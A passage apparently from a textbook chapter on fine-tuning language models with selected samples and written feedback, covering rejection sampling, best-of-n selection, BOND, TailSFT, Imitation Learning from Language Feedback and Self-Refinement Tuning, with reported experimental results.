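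The samples can come from a different model than the one being trained. Dong and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model on a larger LLaMA model's selected answers, and it reached a reward of 0.74, compared with 0.21 when trained on its own. Singh and colleagues likewise got better results from a small PaLM 2 model by training it on a larger one's solutions. A developer training models of several sizes can therefore sample from the largest and use the same dataset for all of them.

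### Best per prompt or best overall

Selection with a verifier can be as simple as keeping the answers that pass. Two rules are common for selecting answers with a reward model. Suppose the policy has written five summaries of each of four forum posts, and we can keep only four summaries.

| Post | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Kept by best per prompt | Kept by best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
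| First date | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | none |
| Lost deposit | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4, 2.2, 2.1, 1.9 |
| Noisy flatmate | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | none |
| Family quarrel | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 | none |

The two rules' selections have only one summary in common. The four summaries that best overall keeps have an average score of 2.15, against 1.2 for best per prompt, but all four are about a lost deposit. Best per prompt keeps a summary of every post, including one whose best available summary may still be poor.

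The higher average may also be meaningless, because Bradley-Terry scores for different prompts needn't share a scale. Adding 3.5 to every score in the last row would leave all the reward model's predicted preferences unchanged, but best overall would then keep three summaries of the family quarrel and one of the lost deposit. Best per prompt would keep the same four, so it is the safer default unless someone has checked that scores are comparable across prompts. If some prompts have no acceptable answer, it's better to read a few of their top picks and drop those prompts than to trust a single cut-off score.

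After selection, a developer should remove near-duplicates, since a confident policy may produce nearly the same answer many times. Exact text matching misses most of these. For mathematics, comparing the equations in two solutions better shows whether they really differ.

### Why easy prompts take over

If a policy writes $n$ answers to a problem and each is correct with probability $p$, the problem contributes about $np$ correct answers to the dataset. The problems that the policy already solves most often therefore contribute the most. The table shows this effect for equal numbers of problems at four difficulty levels, with 32 samples per problem.

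| Solve rate | Correct answers per problem | Share of dataset, keeping all | Share, at most ten per problem | Share, one per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 43% | 31% |
| 50% | 16 | 33% | 42% | 31% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 7% | 14% | 30% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 1% | 1% | 8% |

Without rebalancing, 93% of the data comes from problems that the policy solves at least half the time. Singh and colleagues therefore capped solutions at ten per problem. Keeping only one per problem balances the data further but discards useful variety. Yao and colleagues instead kept every correct answer and averaged the loss within each problem before averaging across problems, which gives the same shares as the last column.

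This averaging also changes what the training aims at. When the dataset includes all the correct answers, the first gradient step for a problem points, on average, along $\nabla p$, so training raises the average solve rate. Dividing by the number of correct answers turns this into

$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p.$$

Raising a solve rate from 1% to 2% now counts for as much as raising one from 40% to 80%.

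The rare correct answers to hard problems are the most likely to be lucky guesses. If half a percent of all samples reach the right final answer by luck, then about one in 180 kept answers is a lucky guess on a problem with a 90% solve rate, compared with one in two on a problem with a 1% solve rate. The more weight a developer gives to hard problems, the more it matters to check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

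### Restarting or continuing, and for how many rounds

Fine-tuning uses the ordinary SFT loss. Dong and colleagues made two passes over each round's data, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. From the second round on, a developer can either continue training the latest model or train the original model on the new data. In both cases, the latest model generates the new samples.

Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continued training on programming problems. Results were similar on APPS, the benchmark they trained on, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *B-STAR* that restarting doesn't scale to large datasets or a steady stream of new ones, and they prefer short rounds in which training continues. Restarting seems the better choice for two or three large rounds because it limits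 how far the model drifts, but it becomes wasteful over many short rounds.

Several rounds can be better than a single large one. On MATH, Singh and colleagues reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. The advantage is small, and each result comes from a single training run. On APPS, which has only about 2,300 training problems, the second round made test results worse while results on the training problems kept improving.

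Repeated rounds with a reward model also risk over-optimisation, because the effective $n$ multiplies from round to round. If a policy learned to imitate best-of-16 perfectly, taking the best of sixteen of its samples would give the same distribution as best-of-256 from the original model. Two rounds need only 32 samples per prompt to get there, so they can move a policy a long way, and over-optimise it, with little sampling. With the flawed scorer in the earlier beach example, going from $n = 16$ to $n = 256$ cut the average quality of the picks by more than half. Real policies imitate imperfectly, so the effective $n$ will be lower than the product, but the product is a useful warning when a plot of quality against $n$ has already shown a peak. Collecting new human comparisons between rounds and retraining the reward model on them reduces the danger.

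The evaluation needs a control because SFT on a model's own unselected answers can also change its results, for instance by making its formatting more consistent. Lambert's companion code for the method trains a second model on the same number of randomly chosen answers to the same prompts. If the model trained on selected answers doesn't beat this control, the scorer isn't helping.

### Llama 2

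Meta's Llama 2 chat models are the best-known early example of the method at scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. As new human comparisons arrived, Meta trained better reward models and used the best one available to select one answer per prompt. Up to the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling. After that, it ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model and then sampled again.

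Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the same selected answers but did not yet analyze how well this worked.

At first, each version learned only from samples that its predecessor had written. The models improved overall but lost some abilities. RLHF-V3, which trained only on samples from RLHF-V2, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds to the dataset. Touvron and colleagues say this considerably improved performance and dealt with the problem, but they give no figures, and they had noticed the loss by reading outputs. The fix is still easy enough to adopt by default, since the old samples already exist.

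"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" reports that the best sampling temperature changed during training. For a model that had been through RLHF, the highest rewards among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. A temperature that suited the first round may therefore produce too little variety in the third.

### Where the method stands now

In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used methods in preference fine-tuning and one of the least documented. Developers can use it after SFT, reinforcement learning on preferences, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He knows of no clear public account of the settings laboratories use for the fine-tuning step. He recommends that teams new to training on preferences start with DPO-style methods and AI-generated comparisons.

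DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes this method clearly. DeepSeek first trained a model with reinforcement learning, then sampled several answers per prompt from it and kept the correct ones, except those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds and used the combined dataset for supervised fine-tuning of a fresh copy of the base model, which it then trained further with reinforcement learning. It also used the dataset to train several smaller models.

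In that recipe, rejection sampling is used to transfer what a model learned in one stage of reinforcement learning to a clean starting point for the next, and to models that never go through reinforcement learning themselves. In the first versions of Llama 2, by contrast, it was the only optimisation method. Leading laboratories publish so little about this that it is hard to say how common either arrangement is in 2026.

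### Keeping the samples varied

Self-training of this kind often stops helping after three to five rounds. To find out why, Zeng and colleagues ran nine rounds on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, drawing 32 samples per problem. The model's single-sample accuracy rose and then levelled off, while the variety of equations in its correct solutions fell sharply.

They also tracked coverage, or pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Because a single lucky success counts, they added a stricter measure that requires several different correct solutions. Both measures rose in the early rounds and then declined, and coverage ended close to that of a model trained with SFT on the original dataset. A round of training can only reinforce solutions the model still produces, so falling coverage is an early sign that further rounds will achieve little.

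Solutions stayed varied when Zeng and colleagues combined the check on the final answer with a process reward model, which rates each step. They suspect that checking only final answers favours a few similar lines of reasoning.

B-STaR chooses the temperature and score threshold again every round. It tries several combinations on a small subset of problems and rates each by how many good answers it keeps and what proportion of the kept answers are good. Both measures matter because keeping only two answers, both correct, gives very little data, while keeping all 64 when 16 are correct mixes the good answers with three times as many bad ones. B-STaR then uses the best combination on the full set of problems for that round. In tests on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it beat versions with fixed settings in mathematics, programming and commonsense reasoning, and its coverage at 32 attempts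 kept improving. Even without the full method, it's worth plotting coverage after every round and raising the temperature when coverage starts to fall.

### Giving harder prompts more samples

Rebalancing after sampling can't recover correct answers that the policy never generated, so Yao and colleagues change how many samples each prompt gets. They treat the problem as noise in the gradient estimate. Training has to estimate each prompt's average gradient over correct answers, and a hard prompt yields very few correct answers to estimate it from.

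A simplified calculation shows where the samples should go. With $n_i$ samples and a solve rate of $p_i$, prompt $i$ yields about $n_i p_i$ correct answers, so the variance of its average gradient is roughly $\sigma_i^2/(n_i p_i)$, where $\sigma_i$ measures how much the gradient varies between correct answers. Minimising the total variance for a fixed number of samples gives

$$n_i \propto \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

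If the gradients vary equally, a problem with a 4% solve rate should get four times as many samples as one with a 64% solve rate. Applied as written, the formula would also assign a huge number of samples to problems that the policy can't solve at all, so any practical version needs a limit.

The full method, GVM-RAFT, tracks each prompt's acceptance rate and gradient size during training and uses them to decide how many samples each prompt gets. Yao and colleagues report that it converged two to four times faster than ordinary RAFT on mathematical reasoning and reached higher accuracy. The same allocation improved GRPO. Their experiments used Qwen models and tasks with a verifier, where solve rates are easy to measure. A simpler alternative is to sample each problem until it has a set number of correct answers or reaches a cap on attempts.

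### Imitating the whole best-of-n distribution

Fine-tuning on the best of $n$ answers uses only the winner and throws away what the scorer said about the rest. BOND (best-of-n distillation), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, starts from the earlier formula for the best-of-n distribution, $\pi_n = n\,Q^{n-1}\pi_0$, where $Q(y)$ is the share of the base model's answers that score below $y$. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

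$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\ln Q(y)] - \ln n.$$

Minimizing this is the same as solving the RLHF problem with $\ln Q$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. A developer can estimate $Q$ by sampling answers from the base model and counting how many score lower.

Using $\ln Q$ limits the effect of an extreme score, because no answer can gain more than the top-ranked ones, however large its raw score. With $n = 16$, an answer at the median loses about 10.4 nats relative to the top of the range, and one at the 95th percentile loses only 0.8. Using $\ln Q$ does not help if the scorer ranks a bad answer first.

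SFT on the winners minimises the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi)$, and BOND combines the two directions. The part with $\ln Q$ needs policy-gradient steps and samples from the policy being trained, so BOND is partly reinforcement learning. Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN method avoids policy-gradient steps. It adds the worst of the $n$ answers to the training data and trains the policy to separate best from worst by as much as best-of-n sampling would.

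### Filtering before reinforcement learning

The SFT model with the highest accuracy may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a group of answers that are all wrong provides no signal about correctness. With four answers per group, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time gives at least one correct answer in only 19% of groups. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of several sampled answers is correct, therefore matters more at this stage than single-sample accuracy. Ordinary SFT can reduce coverage by further raising the probability of answers that the model already writes easily.

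Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, address this by filtering answers according to training progress rather than score. They record the initial model's loss on every training answer. At each step, they drop the answers in the batch whose loss has fallen furthest from the recorded value and train on the rest. The comparison with the initial model matters because a fixed loss threshold would push every answer towards the same probability, including naturally rare ones.

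They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B, an open model, on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets, and tested the resulting models on several benchmarks. Coverage at 16 attempts was higher with TailSFT than with ordinary SFT in 15 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 16.8 percentage points, while single-sample accuracy rose in some comparisons and fell in others. They then ran GRPO from both the TailSFT and ordinary SFT models in five matched comparisons. The TailSFT models finished with higher single-sample accuracy in all five, by 1.2 to 3.9 points, although they had started with lower accuracy in the three programming comparisons.

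One ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) run is enough to see whether TailSFT's filter is likely to help. Malladi and colleagues estimate how much coverage that run lost on some problems and how much it gained on others, counting only problems the base model sometimes solves. The losses were larger than the gains in 11 cases. TailSFT improved coverage in ten of them and made almost no difference in the other.

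These experiments used existing instruction datasets, not answers selected from the model's own samples. On self-generated data, TailSFT might keep many of the easy answers, which make up much of that data. It drops the answers whose loss has fallen most, and easy ones start with a low loss that has little room to fall. A cap on answers per prompt limits the number of easy answers more directly.

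## Rewriting answers from written feedback, then selecting and training

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can't correct a mistake that the policy makes in every sample. Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) can, because it trains on answers that a model has rewritten using people's comments. The steps are:

1. Sample a first draft from the policy.
2. Ask a person to comment on the draft's most important shortcoming.
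3. Give a refining model the prompt, the draft and the comment, and sample several refinements.
4. Score the refinements and keep the best one.
5. Pair it with the prompt alone, leaving out the draft and the comment because users won't supply them, and run SFT on the pairs.
6. Evaluate the new policy, collect comments on its drafts and go round again.

Scheurer and colleagues used FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to write both the drafts and the refinements. They sampled five refinements per draft at a temperature of 1 and cut off any unfinished final sentence. OpenAI didn't allow customers to fine-tune FeedME, so Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 instead, making one pass over the training data because further passes overfitted. Some of the improvement could therefore come from imitating a better model, so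 a control trained on FeedME's first drafts is essential.

### Deriving the method

ILF starts from an ideal distribution over answers, in which better answers are more probable:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{\beta R(x,y)}.$$

$R$ is the quality of the answer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours quality. (This $\beta$ works the opposite way from the one in the RLHF objective, where a larger value holds the policy back.) Bringing the policy $\pi$ as close as possible to $p^*$, measured by $D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, \pi)$, means minimising

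$$-\sum_y p^*(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

which is the SFT loss on answers drawn from $p^*$. Nobody can draw from $p^*$ directly, so ILF uses importance sampling. It draws answers from a more convenient distribution $q$ and corrects for the difference by weighting each one by $p^*/q$.

Here $q$ is the distribution of refinements that steps 1 to 3 produce:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\,f} \pi(y_0 \mid x)\; p(f \mid x, y_0)\; \pi_{\text{refine}}(y \mid x, y_0, f),$$

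where $y_0$ is the draft and $f$ is the comment. Refinements make good proposals because the comment carries information about $R$, so $q$ should lie closer to $p^*$ than the policy does. With $N$ refinements, and weights rescaled to add up to 1, the loss for one prompt is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i \propto \frac{e^{\beta R(x,y_i)}}{q(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The sum in $q$ runs over every possible draft and comment, so these weights are impossible to compute. Scheurer and colleagues assume that $q$ is the same for every refinement, which removes it from the formula. They then let $\beta$ go to infinity, which gives the refinement with the highest $R$ a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The result is ordinary SFT on the best refinement.

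They treat $q$ as constant on the grounds that good feedback makes all the refinements about equally good. But $q$ measures how likely a refinement is, and two equally good summaries can have very different probabilities.

### Five refinements of one summary

Suppose the comment on the beach summary is "Leaves out that this is his first date", and the refining model writes five new versions. The scores and probabilities below are invented.

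| Refinement | Score $R$ | Relative probability under $q$ | Weight with constant $q$, $\beta = 10$ | Exact weight, $\beta = 10$ | Exact weight, $\beta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the first date and the bicycles | 0.90 | 4 | 41% | 17% | 97% |
| Adds only the first date | 0.88 | 20 | 34% | 3% | 3% |
| Adds the first date but drops the request for tips | 0.80 | 10 | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| Calls the date "an inaugural romantic outing" | 0.75 | 0.2 | 9% | 77% | 0% |
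| Repeats the draft | 0.10 | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At $\beta = 10$, the assumption makes a large difference. The exact weights give most of the training signal to the strangest wording, because importance sampling gives a rare draw extra weight to represent the many answers that $q$ undersamples. The most probable refinement here is 200 times as likely as the least probable, but real refinements could easily differ by more. Two 30-token summaries reach that ratio if their log probabilities differ by an average of 0.18 nats per token.

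At $\beta = 100$, the best refinement gets nearly all the weight even when $q$ is included. As $\beta$ grows, any difference in $R$ eventually outweighs any fixed difference in $q$, so in the limit the assumption affects the choice only when two refinements have the same $R$. The second simplification therefore removes most of the error that the first introduces.

But an infinite $\beta$ also undermines the derivation, because $p^*$ then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer that exists, and five refinements are a very poor sample of that distribution. The policy instead learns to imitate best-of-5 sampling from the refining model. Scheurer and colleagues say that ILF, unlike reinforcement learning, is meant to produce a varied set of good answers. Any variety in its training data comes from the drafts, comments and refinements, and the policy can pick up the refining model's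 tendencies along with its corrections.

### What the comments added

Scheurer and colleagues tested the refinements before any training. People compared them with the first drafts on 500 posts and separately judged whether each refinement fixed the main problem raised in the comment.

| Summary | Win rate over the first draft | Fixes the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
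| Rewritten with the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Rewritten with the comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by a person | 83.2% | 74.0% |

Simply asking for a better summary accounted for about half of the improvement over a 50% win rate. The comment added 4.5 points and selection added 5.2. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the comment's contribution to overall quality is rather uncertain. The last column gives clearer evidence that FeedME used the comments, since the share of summaries that fixed the main problem rose by almost 19 points. But 43% of the selected refinements, the ones meant for training, didn't fix it.

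A developer who tests ILF should also have the model write refinements without human comments, for comparison. If these are nearly as good, generating more of them is cheaper than paying people to write comments.

### Training on the refinements

The main experiment used 5,000 posts for training and 698 for testing. Human judges ranked each method's summaries against summaries written by the hired annotators, with ties counting as half a win. The annotators' summaries were a strong baseline, since judges preferred them 72% of the time to the summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. A second evaluation re-rated some of the same summaries alongside those of two new methods.

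| Method | Win rate over human summaries, first evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME, no fine-tuning | 22.5% | |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's first drafts | 27.3% | |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| ILF | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Best-of-64 from FeedME | Higher than all of the above | 45.1% |
| ILF with best-of-64 | | 50.8% |

ILF led training on human summaries by 2.4 points in the first evaluation and 0.6 in the second. Each win rate had a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it is safer to treat the two methods as tied. A tie is still surprising, because the human summaries were much better than the refinements. Scheurer and colleagues attribute it to the refinements being easier to learn from. GPT-3's average loss per token was 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries, so the refinements were closer to what the model would have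 written itself.

ILF scored 4 points higher than the control trained on first drafts. FeedME generated the training answers in both cases, so this difference is the best estimate of what rewriting and selection contributed. It is a modest gain for 5,000 human comments. With 100 comments, ILF and the control tied at 19.6%, below FeedME.

Best-of-64 did much better than any of the fine-tuned models. It used a reward model that Scheurer and colleagues trained on 5,000 comparisons between summaries of the same posts. Annotators took about 62 seconds to make a comparison, 183 to write a comment and 196 to write an ideal summary. For 5,000 posts, that comes to 85, 253 and 272 hours. Writing a comment thus took three times as long as making a comparison and only 7% less time than writing the summary itself. ILF's advantage over best-of-64 was that it needed only one sample per answer at inference.

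Combining the two gave the best result, 50.8%, level with the human summaries. It was also 5.7 points above best-of-64 from FeedME, which suggests the model learned partly different things from the comments and the comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues used best-of-64 to represent learning from comparisons because it is often competitive with RLHF. They did not run PPO, so their results don't show whether ILF can match reinforcement learning.

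They also tried repeating the procedure with 100 new comments per round. After three rounds of continued training, the model won 50.9% of comparisons against one trained from scratch on 300 first-round refinements, so repeating the procedure hadn't helped. When they pooled the refinements from all three rounds and trained GPT-3 on them from scratch, the win rate rose to 55.6%. Pooling two rounds this way gave 48.9%. Forgetting during continued training might explain the difference, as it did for Llama 2's rhyming poems, but the experiment is too small to confirm this.

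### Choosing among refinements

The first version of ILF, described in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), sampled twenty refinements of each draft and kept the one whose embedding was closest to the comment's. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Selecting refinements this way raised their win rate over first drafts from 60.5% to 67.0%. After training on 100 refinements, GPT-3 wrote summaries that people preferred to Reddit users' own 51% of the time.

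The researchers had written those 100 comments themselves, and often described what the improved summary should contain. When 31 hired annotators wrote the comments for the larger study, selecting refinements by their similarity to the comment no longer helped. Refinements selected this way beat randomly selected ones 48.3% of the time, no better than chance. Similarity could favor a bad refinement when a comment describes an error. If the comment says that a summary wrongly calls the couple married, a refinement that still mentions marriage may well be the most similar to it.

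For the larger study, Scheurer and colleagues instead gave FeedME the post, the draft, the comment and a refinement, and asked whether the refinement incorporated the comment. The score is the model's probability of answering "Yes" divided by its combined probability of answering "Yes" or "No". This score gives finer distinctions than a written rating and requires generating only one token.

| How the refinement was chosen | Win rate over a random refinement |
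|---|---|
| Similarity to the comment | 48.3% |
| Yes-or-no question, average of five wordings | 56.0% |
| Reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons | 63.3% |
| Longest refinement | 65.0% |

The win rate depended on how the question was worded. Four of the five wordings won between 55% and 58% of the time, and the fifth won exactly half. Averaging their scores protects against choosing a bad wording, though a 56% win rate is only two standard errors above chance.

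Choosing the longest refinement worked better than asking any of the questions, but Scheurer and colleagues treated length as a rule of thumb for this one task and used the yes-or-no questions in the rest of the study. Length helped here because about 77% of the comments concerned missing information, and the first drafts averaged 29 tokens while the annotators' ideal summaries averaged 41. A 48-token limit also kept the refinements short. On a task without such a limit, the same rule would soon reward padding. Length is still a useful baseline, because a selector that can't beat it may not be worth running.

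A yes-or-no question about whether a refinement addresses the comment can also miss new errors. A refinement can fix the problem described in the comment but introduce another, such as an invented detail, and still deserve a "Yes". It seems better to use the question to remove refinements that ignored the comment, then rank the rest with a reward model that takes only the post and the summary as input. A team can train this reward model on comparisons it already has.

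### Program repair with unit tests

Selecting refinements is much easier in programming, where unit tests can check each one. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) applied ILF to MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python problems with three tests each. The policy, an open model called CodeGen-Mono with 6.1 billion parameters, wrote 30 programs for each problem, and for 321 problems none of the 30 was correct.

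ILF should be most useful on those failures, because rejection-sampling fine-tuning gets no data from them. Annotators picked an incorrect program that looked easy to fix, explained what was wrong, and corrected it with as few edits as possible. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, gives a typical example. A function should add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, but it sorts the list and adds the first three numbers, including any negatives. The annotator explained that the program must ignore negative numbers and zero, and added one line that removes them before sorting.

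CodeGen-Mono was bad at making such repairs when it had only an example in its prompt, succeeding within ten attempts on 13.8% of problems. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy of the model on 44 human repairs, each paired with the incorrect program and the comment. This refining model solved 47% of 128 other problems within ten attempts and 61% within thirty. They chose one correct refinement at random for each problem it solved, which gave them 78 training examples for the final policy.

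| Training data | Correct on one attempt | Correct within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF refinements | 36% | 68% |

All three fine-tuned models trained on the same set of problems. The 10-point gain over the original model is large for 78 examples, although making them also required the 44 repairs used to train the refining model. With only 100 test problems, the 3-point lead over human repairs isn't convincing. The comparison with MBPP's own solutions is more informative, because those programs were also correct, yet training on them reduced single-attempt accuracy. MBPP's solutions contained more code to which CodeGen-Mono assigned very low probability, which is the same explanation that Scheurer and colleagues offer for the human summaries. Corrected versions of the model's own programs also target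 the kinds of mistakes it makes.

Chen and colleagues did not compare ILF with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which would have trained CodeGen-Mono on its own correct answers to the problems it could already solve. Those answers would have cost nothing to annotate, whereas an annotated example took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average. The results show that written comments can lead to correct training answers for problems where 30 samples had produced none, but they don't show that annotation was the best use of the money. The refining model also succeeded less often when the comments covered more bugs. Asking annotators to describe one flaw at a time, as the summarisation study did, should make the refinements more reliable.

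### Replacing the human commenter

A model can write the comments too. The best-known example is the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. A model answers prompts that people or other models wrote to provoke harmful answers. Developers then show it a principle from a written list, the constitution, and ask it to criticise its answer using that principle and then rewrite the answer. They repeat this with other principles, then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. A second stage uses reinforcement learning.

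People write general principles instead of commenting on individual answers. This makes the method much easier to scale than collecting human comments, but it depends on the model's ability to identify what is wrong with an answer. Anthropic also tried asking for a rewrite without a written critique. The critique improved harmlessness scores for smaller models but made no noticeable difference for larger ones. As with FeedME's summaries, much of the improvement came from asking for another version.

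On the programming problems, Chen and colleagues tested model-written comments by having InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, write both the comments and the repairs. Training on the repairs that passed the unit tests gave single-attempt accuracies of 19% and 25%, depending on how many examples were in InstructGPT's prompt. Neither beat the model's 26% before this training. InstructGPT's comments were more often wrong or irrelevant than the annotators' and covered fewer bugs. The experiment changed both the commenter and the repairer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the comments. It also predates far better programming models, and Chen and colleagues expected the gap between model-written and human comments to shrink.

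By 2024, using a strong model to write the feedback worked well on general instructions. *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes Self-Refinement Tuning, a two-stage method. In the first stage, a 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model answers 25,000 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo lists each answer's weaknesses, suggests improvements, gives a score out of ten and writes a better version. After filtering, about 22,000 examples remain. The researchers then fine-tune Tulu 2 models of several sizes to produce an answer, a critique and a refinement in sequence.

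In the second stage, each model criticises and rewrites its own answers to new instructions. Hu and colleagues keep the pairs in which the model scores the rewritten answer above the original, and use them as preference data for DPO.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers against its own, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 9.6% to 20.2% after the first stage and to 25.8% after the second. A Tulu 2 model trained with DPO on about 64,000 existing examples of AI feedback reached 16.5%. But the scores for Self-Refinement Tuning are only for the refined answer, and the model has to write a draft and a critique first, which roughly doubles its output. The final answers were also longer, averaging 1,663 characters compared with 960 for the original model, and GPT-4 Turbo was the teacher as well as the judge.

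Before training, the 13-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 78.9% over an older OpenAI model. Fine-tuning it on the refinements alone, as ILF does, raised this to 84.2%, while training it on the full sequence of draft, critique and refinement raised it to 88.7%. Writing a draft and then a refinement without the critique scored only 83.6%, so the extra text helped only when it included a critique. A developer can therefore get about half of the improvement by training on refinements alone, without the longer outputs that the full sequence requires at inference.

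Scheurer and colleagues had tried something similar with GPT-3, training it to read a first draft and write a comment followed by a refinement. This model won 26.1% of comparisons with human summaries, compared with 36.0% for ordinary ILF. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that writing both was too hard for the model or needed more data. Hu and colleagues had newer models, over four times as many examples, and comments in a fixed format. Any of these differences could explain why critique-then-refine training worked for them.

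Rounds of refinement after the first added little. In a sample of 1,000 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo rated the original answers at 5.4 out of 10, the first refinements at 6.9 and the second at 7.0, and scores then fell slightly. The quality of the refinements mattered more. With 2,000 examples in each group, models trained on refinements that scored 8 did better than those trained on refinements that scored 7, which did better than those trained on refinements that scored 6.

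Letting the critic select refinements can also bias the scores. In Self-Refinement Tuning, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes scored a refinement higher just because its own earlier critique was in the prompt, so Hu and colleagues had it score drafts and refinements separately. ILF's yes-or-no question also includes the comment, which is another reason to rank refinements with a scorer that isn't given the comment.

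The 7-billion-parameter model became a worse critic in the second stage. Its scores agreed with human preferences 68.2% of the time, down from 74.4% after the first stage, while the largest model's agreement barely changed. The smallest model's average result across four benchmarks also fell by a point. A team that lets a model generate its own feedback should therefore set aside some human comparisons and check the model's scores against them after each round.

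### Whether models use the feedback

ILF fails if the refining model can't act on comments. Scheurer and colleagues tested this ability with a simple task, giving GPT-3 models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and telling them to remove up to three of those words and leave everything else unchanged. The smallest model produced exactly the right sentence 1.2% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 38.5% for the 175-billion-parameter model. Training models to follow instructions did not clearly improve the results.

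These results led the researchers to use only the largest models. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, and exact matching was a strict test because any stray change counted as a failure. The results with CodeGen-Mono show that training can also produce a usable refining model. With 6.1 billion parameters, it repaired 2% of programs on a single attempt when given only an example, but 19% after training on 44 repairs.

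More recent models can follow simple corrections but still struggle with harder problems. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) had one model act as a student and another as a teacher that could see the solution. Whenever the student answered incorrectly, the teacher gave a hint without revealing the answer, and the student tried again. They tested three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 on advanced mathematics, programming and reasoning. All four still failed many problems after several hints. GPT-5 generally improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on the mathematics problems, where the two models' first attempts were about equally accurate.

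A model may still fail after several hints because it resisted them, because the problem is too hard or because the hints were unclear. An improvement may come from the extra attempt rather than the hint. The transcripts give more direct evidence of resistance, although they are individual examples. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash considered a correct hint about a differential equation, argued that its original assumption was sound and repeated its wrong answer. After the next hint, it repeated the answer without further reasoning. Newer models may behave differently.

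Klissarov and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to use hints better, with a reward of 1 if the student reached the right answer within a fixed number of turns. After training only on mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult mathematics problems with a teacher. Its average score with a teacher on three other kinds of task rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers left it at 31.9%. Models seem able to learn to use feedback in one subject and apply that skill in others. A model trained this way could be a better refining model for ILF, even if the final policy is trained without reinforcement learning.

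The same training might also make a model too willing to accept bad advice. Klissarov and colleagues raise this risk but leave it to later work. It matters for ILF because human comments are sometimes wrong, and a refining model that always follows them will put their errors into the training data.

Chen and colleagues used a simple test of whether a model responds to the content of a comment. They shuffled the comments so that each program came with one about a different program. CodeGen-Mono's success rate within ten attempts dropped from 13.8% to 4.0%, which shows that the content mattered. A team can run the same test on any refining model before paying for thousands of comments. Adding a few deliberately mistaken comments would also show how often the model follows a correction that makes the answer worse.

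## Training directly on written feedback

ILF trains only on rewritten answers. Other methods use the comment itself in training, so they can learn from answers that nobody has rewritten. One approach trains the model to write the kind of answer a comment describes. Another compares the model's predictions with and without the comment and trains on the difference.

### Asking for an answer that earns praise

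Suppose labellers have commented on thousands of summaries of forum posts. A developer puts each comment in front of the post and uses SFT to train the model to produce the summary that the comment describes. The model learns which summaries go with "leaves out the main point" and which go with "complete and clear". At inference, a program adds "complete and clear" to every prompt to elicit that kind of summary.

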